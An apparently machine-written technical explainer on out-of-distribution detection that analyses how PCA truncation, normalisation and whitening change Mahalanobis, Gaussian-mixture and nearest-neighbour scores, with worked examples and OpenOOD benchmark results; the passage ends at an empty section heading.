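# PCA before Gaussian, mixture and nearest-neighbour scoring in out-of-distribution detection

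## Background on scoring unfamiliar inputs from a network's features

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means recognising inputs that do not come from the same source as a machine-learning model's training data. Inputs that do come from that source are called in-distribution (ID). Detection is needed because an ordinary classifier cannot reject an input. A network trained on ten kinds of object assigns one of the ten to every image, even a photograph of an eleventh kind, and often with high confidence. An OOD detector runs beside the network and flags such inputs, so that the surrounding system can call in a person, move to a safe state or withhold the prediction (Müller and Hein, 2025, *Mahalanobis++*).

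*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) found that earlier work had never precisely defined "same source". It calls a second distribution OOD if some region of inputs and labels holds nearly all of that distribution's probability and essentially none of the training distribution's. For image classifiers, this depends on the labels. An apple is OOD for a classifier of aeroplanes, birds and trucks, but a blurred dog is still ID if dogs are one of the classifier's classes.

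Many detectors use the numbers a network computes from an image rather than the image itself. Each layer of the network turns the previous layer's numbers into new ones, and the list of numbers at a chosen layer is the feature vector z, of length d. The chosen layer is usually the one just before the output layer, where ResNet-18, a small image network common in this literature, has d = 512. Training pulls images of the same class towards similar feature vectors, so ID inputs form clusters. These detectors rely on unfamiliar inputs landing elsewhere, but standard training doesn't guarantee this because it includes no OOD images. Two images that differ in ways irrelevant to the training classes can end up with nearly the same feature vector.

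Many detection methods apply principal component analysis (PCA) to the feature vector before scoring it, reducing it from d numbers to m. Whether this helps depends on the type of score and on where in feature space unfamiliar inputs differ from familiar ones.

### Scores, thresholds and error rates

A detector reduces the feature vector to one number, the OOD score, where higher means less like the training data (many papers use the opposite sign). It flags the input if the score reaches a threshold and accepts it otherwise. Researchers commonly choose the threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs, which requires no OOD examples.

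Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* that the best possible score is, in theory, the OOD density at the input divided by the ID density there. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other score catches more OOD inputs at the same rate of false alarms. In deployment, nobody knows the OOD density. A detector that flags inputs where the ID density is low therefore assumes, in effect, that OOD inputs are spread evenly over the feature space. If they are not, even a perfect estimate of the ID density can rank inputs badly. What counts as an even spread also differs between the full space and a reduced one.

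Two metrics summarise how well a score separates OOD from ID inputs. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen OOD input scores higher than a randomly chosen ID input. FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs wrongly accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs, so lower is better. A detector that scores at random has an AUROC of 50% and an FPR95 of 95%.

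Suppose twenty ID images score 1, 2, 3, ..., 20, and five OOD images score 10.5, 16.5, 22, 25 and 30. There are 100 pairs of one OOD and one ID image. The OOD image at 10.5 scores higher than ten ID images, the one at 16.5 scores higher than sixteen, and the other three score higher than all twenty. The OOD image therefore scores higher in 86 of the 100 pairs, and the AUROC is 86%. For FPR95, the threshold lies between 19 and 20, so that it accepts nineteen of the twenty ID images. Two of the five OOD images also fall below it, so the FPR95 is 40%.

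FPR95 is short for "false positive rate at 95% true positive rate", but papers differ on which inputs are the positives. The definition above takes ID as the positive class. Zhang and colleagues and Paplhám and colleagues take OOD as positive, so their false positives are ID inputs wrongly flagged as OOD. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for detectors in reinforcement learning, also computes the rate this way, with a threshold that catches at least 95% of the anomalies. In the example, catching at least 95% of the five OOD images means catching all five, so the threshold has to drop to 10.5. Ten of the twenty ID images then score above it, and the same scores give a rate of 50% instead of 40%. AUROC is the same under either convention, provided the sign of the score flips along with the labels. Müller and Hein use OpenOOD's test sets but fix the 95% on the ID side, so two FPR figures for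 the same images may measure different errors.

### Principal component analysis on a network's features

Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Kernel PCA for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, lay out the procedure for network features. Start with the feature vectors z₁ to z_N of N training images. Average them to get the mean μ, and subtract μ from each one (this is centring). Then form the covariance matrix

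C = (1/N) × the sum over i of (zᵢ − μ)(zᵢ − μ)ᵀ,

a d × d table whose entries record how each pair of features varies together. Next, find its eigenvectors, the directions u that C stretches without turning, so that Cu = λu. There are d of them at right angles to one another. Each one is a component, and its stretching factor λ is its eigenvalue.

The variance of the training features along a unit direction u is uᵀCu, which for an eigenvector equals its eigenvalue λ. When the components are sorted from largest eigenvalue to smallest, the first is the direction in which the training features vary most, and the second is the direction of greatest variance at right angles to the first. Fang and colleagues omit the factor 1/N, which multiplies every eigenvalue by N but does not change the directions or their order.

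To reduce, keep the top m components as the columns of a matrix Uₘ. A new input with feature vector z then becomes the m numbers

y = Uₘᵀ(z − μ),

with μ and Uₘ fixed from the training data. Each of these numbers mixes all d original features. PCA does not pick out a subset of them, as the lecture notes *Introduction to Machine Learning for the Sciences* (2021) stress. The explained variance is the sum of the m retained eigenvalues divided by the sum of all d. Whatever part of z − μ lies in the discarded directions is the residual, and its length is the PCA reconstruction error.

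For example, suppose two features each have variance 5 and their covariance is 3. The first component is the direction in which both features rise together, with eigenvalue 8, and the second is the direction in which one rises as the other falls, with eigenvalue 2. The first component alone explains 80% of the variance. If only that component is kept, an input 3 above the mean on one feature and 1 above it on the other has a projection of about 2.83 and a residual of length about 1.41.

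The same quantities give the Mahalanobis distance, which is the distance from a mean after the coordinate along each principal direction is divided by that direction's standard deviation. Oursland (2024), in *Interpreting Neural Networks through Mahalanobis Distance*, writes its square as the sum of each component's squared coordinate divided by its eigenvalue. For the input above, the sum is 8/8 + 2/2 = 2. The input is one standard deviation from the mean in each direction, although it is twice as far away along the first. Rescaling the directions so that each has variance one is called whitening. Because whitening magnifies the low-variance directions, removing them affects a Mahalanobis score more than a Euclidean distance.

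The procedure uses no class labels or OOD data. PCA ranks directions by how much the ID features vary along them, and this ranking may be unrelated to the directions in which an unfamiliar input differs from the ID data.

### The pipeline and its choices

Izzo, Bardaro and Matteucci (2026), in *Act, Think or Abstain*, built a detector that includes every step of the design. Their network controls a robot from camera images and a written instruction, and the detector must classify the task as familiar or unfamiliar before the robot moves.

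The first step is to choose which features to extract. In one study, the features were the averaged last layer of the image encoder (768 numbers) and the averaged last layer of the text decoder (960 numbers).

The next choice is whether to normalise the feature vectors, usually by dividing each by its own length so that only its direction remains. Izzo and colleagues did this to the image and text vectors before joining them into one. Fang and colleagues give a reason specific to PCA. OOD feature vectors often differ in length from ID ones, so subtracting the ID mean leaves them badly off-centre. Normalising can also help without PCA. Across 44 networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, Müller and Hein found that it lowered the average FPR95 of a Mahalanobis score from 42.5% to 34.9%, although three of the networks did not improve.

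The third choice is m. The robot detector keeps 64 components, which by the authors' account preserve 95% of the variance.

After PCA shortens the feature vectors, one either fits a density to them or stores them for a nearest-neighbour search. Izzo and colleagues tried both, using a mixture of three Gaussians for the density and the distance to the closest stored vector for the search. The search takes more computation per input as the number of stored vectors grows, while the mixture takes a fixed amount.

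The last step is to set a threshold on the score. *Comprehensive OOD Detection Improvements* (Lakkapragada, Raff and colleagues, 2024) inserts PCA before several existing scores, leaves the other steps unchanged, and describes a threshold that accepts 95% of the training data. Setting the threshold on held-out ID data is safer, because a stored training vector is its own nearest neighbour at distance zero, and a fitted density tends to fit its training points better than new points from the same source. Izzo and colleagues instead train a small second network to turn the scores into one of three decisions (act, reason further, abstain). Unlike a threshold set on ID data, this requires recorded failures as well as successes.

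### Two scores that later work builds on

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018) introduced the standard Gaussian score in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*. They compute the mean feature vector of each class and one tied covariance matrix, shared by all classes and measured around each class's own mean. The matrix C of the PCA step differs because it also includes the spread between classes. The OOD score is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean. They argue that if each class were Gaussian with a shared covariance, the class probabilities would have exactly the form that a standard classifier's output layer computes. This does not imply that a trained classifier's features are Gaussian, and they write only that the features "might" be. With a network trained on CIFAR-10 (small images of ten kinds of object) and photographed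 house numbers as OOD, the plain distance had an FPR95 of 45.5%, against 67.5% for the network's own top class probability. Perturbing the input slightly and combining several layers lowered the distance's FPR95 to 3.6%, but later work has mostly used only the features just before the output layer.

Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) dropped the Gaussian assumption in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* after a statistical test rejected it for their features. They scale every training feature vector to length one, store them all, and score a new input by its Euclidean distance to the k-th nearest stored vector, with k = 50 for CIFAR-10. On the same CIFAR-10 network, their nearest-neighbour (kNN) score had an average FPR95 of 29.15% over five OOD sets, compared with 37.94% for the Mahalanobis score. On house numbers, however, the Mahalanobis score was far better, with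 an FPR95 of 9.24% compared with 27.97% for kNN.

### The OpenOOD v1.5 benchmark

Results like these are hard to compare across papers because authors choose their own OOD sets. OpenOOD v1.5 uses four fixed ID sets and pairs each with near-OOD sets, which closely resemble the training classes, and less similar far-OOD sets.

| ID set | Main network | Near-OOD sets | Far-OOD sets |
|---|---|---|---|
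| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18, three training runs | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18, three training runs | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
| ImageNet-200 | ResNet-18, three training runs | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O |
| ImageNet-1K | ResNet-50, one pre-trained model | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O |

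ImageNet-1K has 1,000 classes and about 1.2 million training images, and ImageNet-200 is a 200-class subset of it. For the CIFAR sets, Zhang and colleagues separate near from far by content. The near sets, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, show objects, as CIFAR-10 does, while the far sets show digits (MNIST and SVHN), textures and scenes. Sorting by content doesn't work well with ImageNet's 1,000 varied classes, so there they sort by how well existing detectors perform on each set. SSB-hard (49,000 images from 980 other ImageNet categories) and NINCO (5,879 hand-picked images) proved hard, so they form the near group. Near-OOD detection on ImageNet is therefore harder than far-OOD detection partly because the groups were defined by difficulty.

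The main results are AUROCs averaged over the OOD sets in each group. Zhang and colleagues removed images that overlapped with the ID classes from some sets (1,203 from Tiny ImageNet and 1,305 from Places365). Müller and Hein report that most OOD sets in OpenOOD still contain some ID images, so they give separate results for NINCO, which has been cleaned of them. The standard test also excludes ID images with altered appearance. When Zhang and colleagues added corrupted, restyled and re-collected ImageNet pictures to the ID side, near-OOD AUROC fell by more than 10% for most detectors.

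Settings such as m and k need tuning data. OpenOOD supplies a validation set of ID images and another of OOD images whose classes do not appear in the OOD test sets. Its automatic search keeps the value that gives the best AUROC on these two sets. Tuning a detector this way therefore uses OOD examples, though not the ones in the test.

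## How dropping principal components changes a score

Take the mean μ and covariance C of the ID features as exactly known, leaving aside the errors that come from estimating them on a finite training set. Write yᵢ for a feature vector's coordinate along the i-th component and λᵢ for that component's eigenvalue. The two distances from the mean are then

squared Mahalanobis distance = y₁²/λ₁ + y₂²/λ₂ + ... + y_d²/λ_d,

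squared Euclidean distance = (y₁² + ... + yₘ²) + (yₘ₊₁² + ... + y_d²).

In the second line, the first bracket is the retained part and the second is the squared length of the residual. A kNN score uses the distance between two feature vectors instead of the distance from the mean. The same split applies with yᵢ replaced by the difference between the two vectors' coordinates, because μ cancels when one vector is subtracted from the other.

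Keeping all d components changes neither the Euclidean nor the Mahalanobis distance. PCA then only moves the origin and rotates the axes, so lengths stay the same and the Mahalanobis sum keeps all d terms. Any change comes from truncating to the first m components, which deletes the remaining terms from both sums. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, call the Mahalanobis sum over a chosen subset of directions a partial Mahalanobis distance. No term is negative, so truncation cannot increase an input's distance from the ID data. It can reduce the distances of ID inputs too, so an OOD input can move up or down in the ranking.

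Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025), in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, write the Mahalanobis score as the squared Euclidean distance from the mean multiplied by a weighted average of the inverse eigenvalues 1/λᵢ. Each weight is the share of the input's squared distance that lies along the i-th eigenvector. Two inputs equally far from the mean can therefore have very different scores, with the higher score going to the input that deviates in directions where ID features hardly vary.

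### A worked example

Suppose three principal directions have eigenvalues 9, 1 and 0.01, so their standard deviations are 3, 1 and 0.1. Keeping the first two preserves 99.9% of the variance. Relative to the mean, point A lies at (6, 2, 0) and point B at (0, 0, 0.5).

| Point | Squared Mahalanobis, all three | Squared Mahalanobis, first two | Euclidean, all three | Euclidean, first two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
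| A (6, 2, 0) | 36/9 + 4/1 = 8 | 8 | 6.32 | 6.32 |
| B (0, 0, 0.5) | 0.25/0.01 = 25 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |

B is five standard deviations from the mean in the third direction, so the full Mahalanobis score ranks it far above A. In the form Janiak and colleagues use, A scores 40 × 0.2 = 8 and B scores 0.25 × 100 = 25. After PCA drops the third direction, B lies exactly on the mean, so no threshold can detect it.

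Euclidean distance from the mean fails to flag B in either case, because B is at most 0.5 from the mean, while the root-mean-square distance for ID points is 3.16. A kNN score also misses B. The expected squared distance to a random ID point is 10.26 from B and 20.02 from another random ID point. Truncation changes these to 10 and 20.

Truncation makes A easier to distinguish from ID inputs, although its score stays at 8. If the ID features are Gaussian, 4.6% of ID inputs score 8 or more over three directions, but only 1.8% do over two. The threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs drops from 7.81 to 5.99, so A exceeds it by 2.01 instead of 0.19. The argument for truncating a Mahalanobis score is that a direction in which OOD inputs look like ID ones adds only extra variation. Janiak and colleagues found that whether real OOD inputs resemble A or B varies between networks.

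### How much of a typical distance disappears

Over ID inputs, yᵢ² averages λᵢ, so each term yᵢ²/λᵢ of the squared Mahalanobis distance averages 1, whether its direction carries half the variance or a millionth of it. The sum over all d directions therefore averages d. Cutting 512 components to 64 lowers the average ID score from 512 to 64, a drop of 87.5%, even if the 448 discarded directions hold only 5% of the variance.

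The squared difference between two independent ID inputs along direction i averages 2λᵢ, so their expected squared Euclidean distance is twice the total variance, whether or not the features are Gaussian. Dropping directions that hold 5% of the variance reduces this expected squared distance by exactly 5%. PCA at a conventional level of explained variance therefore changes a Mahalanobis score far more than a kNN score on unwhitened features.

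The 5% is an average over random pairs, but a kNN score uses the closest pairs. Close neighbours differ less in the high-variance directions than random pairs do, so the discarded directions can account for more than 5% of the distance between them. The figure also doesn't apply to OOD inputs, whose residual can be any share of the distance. Still, a residual must be large compared with the whole distance to change a Euclidean score, whereas it can change a Mahalanobis score if it is large compared with the small standard deviation of its own direction.

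### Distance concentration and effective dimension

A common argument for reducing features before a nearest-neighbour search is distance concentration. As the number of dimensions grows, the gap between the farthest and nearest points shrinks towards zero relative to the nearest distance. Ghosal, Sun and Li (2024) apply this 1999 result of Beyer and colleagues to OOD detection in *How to Overcome Curse-of-Dimensionality for Out-of-Distribution Detection?* They illustrate the problem with 50,000 points spread at random through a 2,048-dimensional cube with sides of length 1. A smaller cube needs sides of about 0.996 to hold ten of the points, so the neighbourhood covers almost the full range of every feature.

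That example assumes that the points fill the space evenly, which network features do not. The effect comes from averaging. A squared distance is a sum of d terms. If the terms are independent and similar in size, the sum grows in proportion to d but its random variation grows only with the square root of d, so the relative variation shrinks as 1/√d. *PACE* (2026), a paper on tracing how cells develop, describes this for pairwise distances. If a few terms dominate the sum, there is much less averaging, no matter how many small terms there are.

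For Gaussian features this can be worked out exactly. The squared distance between two points has mean 2 × Σλᵢ and standard deviation √(8 × Σλᵢ²). The second divided by the first is √(2/d_eff), where

d_eff = (λ₁ + λ₂ + ... + λ_d)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + ... + λ_d²)

is the effective dimension, also known as the participation ratio. It ranges from 1, when one direction has all the variance, to d, when all directions have the same. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (2025) describes it as a softer version of a matrix's rank. If n eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, it is exactly n, and lowering one of the n puts it between n − 1 and n. In the worked example it is 1.22, although d is 3. The table shows how far it can fall below d for 512 features.

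| Pattern of the 512 eigenvalues | Effective dimension | Standard deviation of the squared distance, relative to its mean |
|---|---|---|
| All equal | 512 | 6% |
| i-th eigenvalue proportional to 1/i | 28 | 27% |
| Each eigenvalue half the one before | 3 | 82% |

Jung and Marron (2009), in *PCA consistency in high dimension, low sample size context*, prove a version that doesn't need Gaussian data. As d grows, the distances between points become nearly equal if d_eff grows without limit, provided that the whitened coordinates have bounded fourth moments and are not too strongly dependent. The condition on d_eff holds when the eigenvalues are equal or a few are moderately larger than the rest, but not when they fall exponentially or in proportion to 1/i^β with β above 1. *On high-dimensional modifications of the nearest neighbor classifier* (2024), citing work from 2007, similarly notes that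 distances concentrate less when variables are strongly correlated, and that the concentration depends on the data's intrinsic dimension. Intrinsic dimension also accounts for data lying on a curved surface, which can't be detected from the eigenvalues of one covariance matrix.

The proviso about dependence matters for neural networks. Jung and Marron give a counterexample in which half the points come from a Gaussian with variance 1 in every direction and half from one with a larger variance σ². All features are uncorrelated with equal variance, so d_eff equals d. Yet the points fall into two groups, with lengths near √d and σ√d, and the distances between points never become equal. Network features can behave similarly, since their lengths often vary more than a Gaussian allows. Clusters also help keep distances informative. *Breaking the curse of dimensionality with Isolation Kernel* (2021)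 interprets the result of Beyer and colleagues to mean that a nearest-neighbour search in high dimensions can still find the right cluster, though it cannot reliably single out the closest point in it. An OOD detector mostly needs to find the right cluster.

Concentration is not harmful in itself. *On high-dimensional modifications of the nearest neighbor classifier* proves that the error of an ordinary kNN classifier goes to zero as the number of dimensions grows if the squared separation of the class means, per dimension, exceeds the difference between the class variances. When groups have different typical distances, less variation around those distances makes the groups easier to tell apart. The harm comes from directions that add variation without widening the gap between the typical distances. Kabán (2011), in *On the distance concentration awareness of certain data reduction techniques*,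 assumed a linear model of signal plus noise and found that the reductions that guard against concentration include Fisher's linear discriminant analysis. This method looks for directions where class means differ most relative to the spread within classes, so unlike PCA, it needs class labels.

PCA at the usual settings barely reduces the concentration of unwhitened distances. Suppose it discards the smallest eigenvalues, which together account for 5% of the variance. The numerator of d_eff shrinks to 0.95² = 90.25% of its original value, while the denominator loses at most 5%, because the discarded eigenvalues are the smallest. The effective dimension therefore falls by between 5% and 9.75%, and the relative variation of squared distances rises by at most slightly more than 5%. If a kNN score on unwhitened features improves much after such a cut, reduced concentration is unlikely to be the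 reason.

### Standardising, normalising and whitening

Standardising means dividing each original feature by its own standard deviation. This leaves the correlations in place, as Kessy, Lewin and Strimmer (2015) point out in *Optimal Whitening and Decorrelation*, so PCA can still find structure in the data. It now uses the correlation matrix instead of the covariance matrix, and generally finds different components. *Seven confluence principles*, a statistical study of atomic charges, gives a simple test of the difference. Doubling one variable's values and running PCA again changes the components of the covariance matrix but not those of the correlation matrix.

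Standardising the features has no effect on a Mahalanobis distance if all d components are kept, because any invertible linear change to the features also changes the covariance in a way that cancels the effect. It can have a large effect when components are dropped, because it changes which directions PCA discards. If the three directions of the worked example are the original features, standardising gives each of them variance 1, so variance is no longer a reason to discard the third rather than the first. Euclidean distances change even when all components are kept, because features that hardly varied now count as much as the others.

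Standardising can also raise the effective dimension, d_eff. If the standardised features are uncorrelated, their eigenvalues are all equal and d_eff equals d, the case in which distances concentrate most. *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (2026) standardised Gaussian, uniform, heavy-tailed and sparse data, found that the relative variation of distances fell with dimension in the same way for all four, and concluded that concentration is intrinsic to high-dimensional geometry. This finding doesn't carry over to network features with a steep spectrum, where d_eff is well below d.

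Length-normalising, unlike standardising, is not a linear map, so it changes a Mahalanobis score even if PCA keeps every component. Müller and Hein show why this can help. For a Gaussian with mean μ and covariance Σ, the squared length of a feature vector should stay close to the sum of Σ's eigenvalues plus the squared length of μ. In SwinV2-B, an image network with 1,024 features, lengths vary far more than they would if the features were Gaussian, both within classes and between them. Inputs with short feature vectors received low OOD scores whether they were ID or not. Normalising lowered the FPR95 on NINCO from 58.2% to 31.3%.

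The benefit of normalising depends on the network. Janiak and colleagues found that across twelve ImageNet networks, normalising lowered the average FPR95 of a Mahalanobis score only from 37.2% to 36.0%. For one vision transformer, it raised FPR95 from 35.7% to 38.7%. They also tried dividing each feature vector by its length raised to a power β, where β = 0 leaves the features unchanged and β = 1 is ordinary normalisation. Choosing β for each network from ID data gave an average FPR95 of 35.3%. All these scores use the full set of directions, so they don't show how normalising and truncation combine.

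The order of normalisation and PCA affects the score. Normalising the vectors to length one before PCA removes variation in length, so the components describe only differences in angle. The squared distance between two normalised vectors is 2 − 2cos θ, where θ is the angle between them, so Euclidean distance and angle rank neighbours identically. After PCA centres and truncates the vectors, their lengths are no longer equal and the two rankings can differ. Normalising again after PCA produces a different score.

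Whitening usually follows PCA and rescales only the retained components, as *Bayesian Matrix Decomposition and Applications* (2023) describes. The Euclidean distance from the mean in the whitened space is the Mahalanobis distance, so a kNN search on whitened features uses the Mahalanobis weighting. Each retained direction contributes an average of 2 to the squared distance between two ID points, regardless of its original variance, and the effective dimension equals m, the number of retained components. Cutting 512 whitened directions to 64 raises the relative variation of squared distances from 6% to 18% for Gaussian features. Dimension reduction has a large effect on concentration after whitening, largely because whitening makes the concentration so strong.

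Kessy and colleagues stress that whitening is not unique. Infinitely many matrices W satisfy WᵀW = C⁻¹ and so turn the covariance C into the identity. They differ only by a rotation of the whitened space, so the choice between them does not affect distances unless the detector then deletes coordinates. PCA whitening orders the coordinates by how much of the original variation they carry, whereas ZCA whitening rotates the result back towards the original features. Deleting the last ZCA-whitened coordinates therefore does not delete the low-variance directions.

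### Total and within-class covariance

A simple identity links the total covariance C, which standard PCA uses, to the tied covariance in the Gaussian score of Lee and colleagues:

C = S_w + S_b,

where S_w is the within-class (tied) covariance and S_b is the covariance of the class means around the overall mean, with each class weighted by its size. A direction can rank high in C because inputs of the same class vary along it, or because the classes lie far apart along it. Only the first of these counts in S_w.

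Suppose two equally common classes have means at −3 and +3 on one axis and at 0 on a second. Within each class, the variance is 0.25 on the first axis and 4 on the second. The total variances are then 9.25 and 4, so if only one component is kept, PCA on C keeps the first axis and PCA on S_w keeps the second. An input at (0, 0), halfway between the classes, has a full squared Mahalanobis distance of 9/0.25 = 36 to either class mean. PCA on C preserves this distance, while PCA on S_w reduces it to 0. An input at (3, 10) has a full squared distance of 100/4 = 25 to the nearer class mean, which PCA on S_w preserves and PCA on C reduces to 0.

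With K classes, the class means differ from the overall mean in at most K − 1 independent directions, or nine for CIFAR-10. Kamoi and Kobayashi ran PCA on the total covariance of a CIFAR-10 network with 512 features, then trained a simple classifier on subsets of the components. The first nine gave 94.1% accuracy, the same as all 512. The other 503 gave 20.5%, where guessing gives 10%. On this network, the top components contained nearly everything that separates the classes. PCA doesn't guarantee this, because the directions of greatest overall variance may not be the ones that best separate groups. *Dimension reduction for data of unknown cluster structure* (2014) proposes a transformation to apply before PCA for this reason.

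Bolluyt and Comaniciu (2026), in *ReMaD*, truncate the within-class covariance S_w instead of C. They use large pre-trained image models on tasks the models were not trained for, and argue that such a task may occupy only a small part of the feature space. The unused directions have eigenvalues near zero, so a Mahalanobis distance magnifies any noise in them. They choose S_w so that the retained directions describe variation around the class clusters, which determines whether an input belongs to one. Their experiments don't test whether S_w works better than C, because they compare the truncated score only with the full Mahalanobis and Euclidean distances.

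A detector can also use both matrices by reducing the features with C and then fitting class means and a tied covariance to the reduced features. The components of C generally differ from those of S_w, so truncation no longer removes individual terms from the class-based Mahalanobis sum, although the distance still cannot grow. Explained variance can also be misleading here. In the two-class example, the first axis alone keeps 70% of the total variance but only 6% of the within-class variance, which is the part that the Gaussian score uses.

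The relative Mahalanobis distance, one of the scores that Janiak and colleagues test, takes the squared distance to a class mean under S_w and subtracts the squared distance to the overall mean under C. With suitably chosen axes, every direction in which the class means coincide contributes equally to both distances, so those contributions cancel. The score therefore depends on at most K − 1 directions, chosen by class separation instead of variance. For a CIFAR-10 network with 512 features, that is at most nine directions, so the score discards most of the feature space without PCA. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes and a network of 768 features, K − 1 exceeds the number of features d, and the cancellation may not remove any directions.

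## Gaussian and Gaussian-mixture densities after PCA

The distances so far were computed from a known mean and covariance. A real detector has to estimate both from training features, and a more flexible density has more parameters to estimate. PCA helps Gaussian and mixture scores largely by reducing the number of parameters.

### From one Gaussian to a mixture

The simplest density is a single Gaussian over all the ID features, with mean μ and covariance C. At a reduced feature vector y of length m, its log density is

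log p(y) = −½ × (m log 2π + log|C| + D²),

where D² is the squared Mahalanobis distance from μ and |C| is the determinant of C, the product of its eigenvalues. Only D² depends on the input, so the log density and the distance rank inputs identically.

A single Gaussian can assign high density to the empty space between classes. Lee and colleagues avoid this by using a separate mean for each class and one covariance shared by all classes. A more flexible model also gives each class its own covariance. *A Bayesian Nonparametric Perspective on Mahalanobis Distance for Out of Distribution Detection* (Linderman, Chen and Linderman, 2025) compared the covariance matrices of ImageNet's 1,000 classes in the features of a vision transformer. The matrices differed more than sampling error alone would explain. Classes that varied more than average in one direction also tended to vary more in the others.

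A Gaussian mixture drops the assumption that each class forms one Gaussian cloud. Its density is

p(y) = w₁N(y; μ₁, Σ₁) + ... + w_K N(y; μ_K, Σ_K),

where the weights wⱼ add up to 1 and each mixture part has its own mean and covariance. One can fit a single mixture to all the ID features without using labels, as Izzo and colleagues do for their robot, or a separate mixture to each class.

A mixture of K parts with full covariances has K × m parameters for the means, K × m(m + 1)/2 for the covariances and K − 1 for the weights. The robot detector has three parts, so it has 4,486,754 parameters at the full length of 1,728 and 6,434 at m = 64. The next table gives the counts for a ten-class problem.

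| Density, ten classes | Parameters at d = 512 | Parameters at m = 64 |
|---|---|---|
| One Gaussian | 131,840 | 2,144 |
| One Gaussian per class, tied covariance | 136,457 | 2,729 |
| One Gaussian per class, separate covariances | 1,318,409 | 21,449 |
| Three mixture parts per class | 3,955,229 | 64,349 |

### Fitting by expectation-maximisation

If each class is one Gaussian, the labels show which vectors to average for its mean and covariance. Nothing shows which vectors belong to which part of a mixture. Expectation-maximisation (EM) alternates between guessing the memberships and re-estimating the parts:

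1. Choose K and starting values for the weights, means and covariances.
2. For each training vector yᵢ, compute the share that belongs to part j, rᵢⱼ = wⱼN(yᵢ; μⱼ, Σⱼ) / p(yᵢ).
3. Add up each part's shares to get Nⱼ. Set wⱼ to Nⱼ/N, set μⱼ to the average of the training vectors weighted by rᵢⱼ, and set Σⱼ to the covariance around that mean with the same weights.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the total log-likelihood stops rising.

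In a mixture of two equally weighted one-dimensional Gaussians with variance 1 and means 0 and 4, a training value of 1 has densities proportional to e^(−0.5) under the first component and e^(−4.5) under the second. So 98.2% of the value counts towards the first component and 1.8% towards the second.

No round of EM lowers the log-likelihood, but EM can stop at a local maximum, so Izzo and colleagues run it from five random starts. A part can also collapse onto a few vectors. In m dimensions, the covariance of a part with m or fewer vectors has no inverse, and the likelihood can grow without limit as the part narrows. At 512 dimensions, a part therefore needs more than 512 vectors for its density to be defined.

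More parts always allow a higher likelihood on the training data, so the likelihood alone cannot choose K. The usual remedy is the Bayesian information criterion,

BIC = (number of parameters) × log N − 2 × log-likelihood,

with the lowest value winning. The penalty depends heavily on dimension. With 5,000 training vectors, an extra part at m = 64 has to raise the average log-likelihood per vector by 1.8 to pay for itself. At 512 dimensions it has to raise it by 112. Fitting before or after PCA can therefore lead to a different K, even if the data have the same clusters.

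BIC selects the mixture that best describes the ID data, which isn't necessarily the one that detects best. Izzo and colleagues instead chose K = 3 by how well the detector separated successful from failed robot runs in validation data, which requires examples of failure. *GEM* (2025), a detector for software agents that operate phone and computer screens, avoids fitting a mixture in high dimensions by replacing each feature vector with its distance from the ID mean. It then fits a one-dimensional mixture to those distances, using BIC to choose the number of components. This leaves few parameters to estimate but discards all information about direction.

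### Log-likelihood and distance to the nearest part

A mixture's natural OOD score is its negative log-likelihood. Many detectors use the smallest squared Mahalanobis distance to any part instead. Apart from a constant, the log-likelihood is

log Σⱼ exp(log wⱼ − ½ log|Σⱼ| − ½Dⱼ²),

so the minimum distance replaces a sum over parts with the largest term and drops the weights and log-determinants.

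With a tied covariance and equal weights, only the first change matters. Morteza and Li (2022), in *Provable Guarantees for Understanding Out-of-Distribution Detection*, propose the full sum as a score. They call it GEM, but it is unrelated to the screen-agent detector of the same name. They show that it exceeds the largest term by at most log K, which is 2.3 for ten classes. For comparison, ½D² has a standard deviation of 16 across ID inputs at 512 dimensions and 5.7 at 64. The sum and the minimum distance performed almost identically in their tests. Averaged over six OOD sets, the FPR95 was 37.21% for the sum and 36.96% for the minimum distance with CIFAR-10 as ID, and 57.03% and 57.01% with CIFAR-100. The difference could matter more when PCA keeps very few dimensions, because log K stays the same while the spread of distances shrinks.

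The two scores are still not equivalent. The minimum distance is a monotone transformation of the log-likelihood for one Gaussian but, as Morteza and Li prove, not for a mixture of several. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) wrongly states the mixture case as a theorem. As a counterexample, suppose two equally common classes on a line have variance 1 and means −1 and +1. The points 0 and 2 are both at distance 1 from the nearest mean, but the density at 0 is almost twice the density at 2 because both classes contribute equally at 0.

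With separate covariances, the log-determinants matter much more. Suppose two equally common, well-separated classes in 64 dimensions have variance 1 and variance 4 in every direction. Their log-determinants are 0 and 88.7, so on the scale D² + log|Σ| a typical input from the narrow class scores 64 and one from the broad class scores 153. A log-likelihood threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs lies near 168 and rejects a tenth of the broad class but almost none of the narrow one. The detector therefore flags an OOD input near the narrow class only if its squared distance exceeds 168, compared with 84 for the minimum-distance score.

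Neither choice is right in general. Ranking by density is best if OOD inputs are spread evenly over the reduced space, in which case the sparse outskirts of a broad class are suspicious. The minimum distance gives every class about the same rate of false alarms, which may matter more to a user. These are different detectors, but software does not always keep them separate. The mixture detector in the open-source library pytorch-ood fits a separate covariance to each class. The documentation in pytorch-ood's *Source code for pytorch_ood.detector.gmm* gives the score as the negative mixture log-likelihood, but the scoring function returns the minimum squared distance divided by d. According to a comment in the code, dropping the other terms preserves the ranking because they are constant per class. However, they differ between classes, so dropping them can change the ranking.

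### What estimation error does to a fresh input

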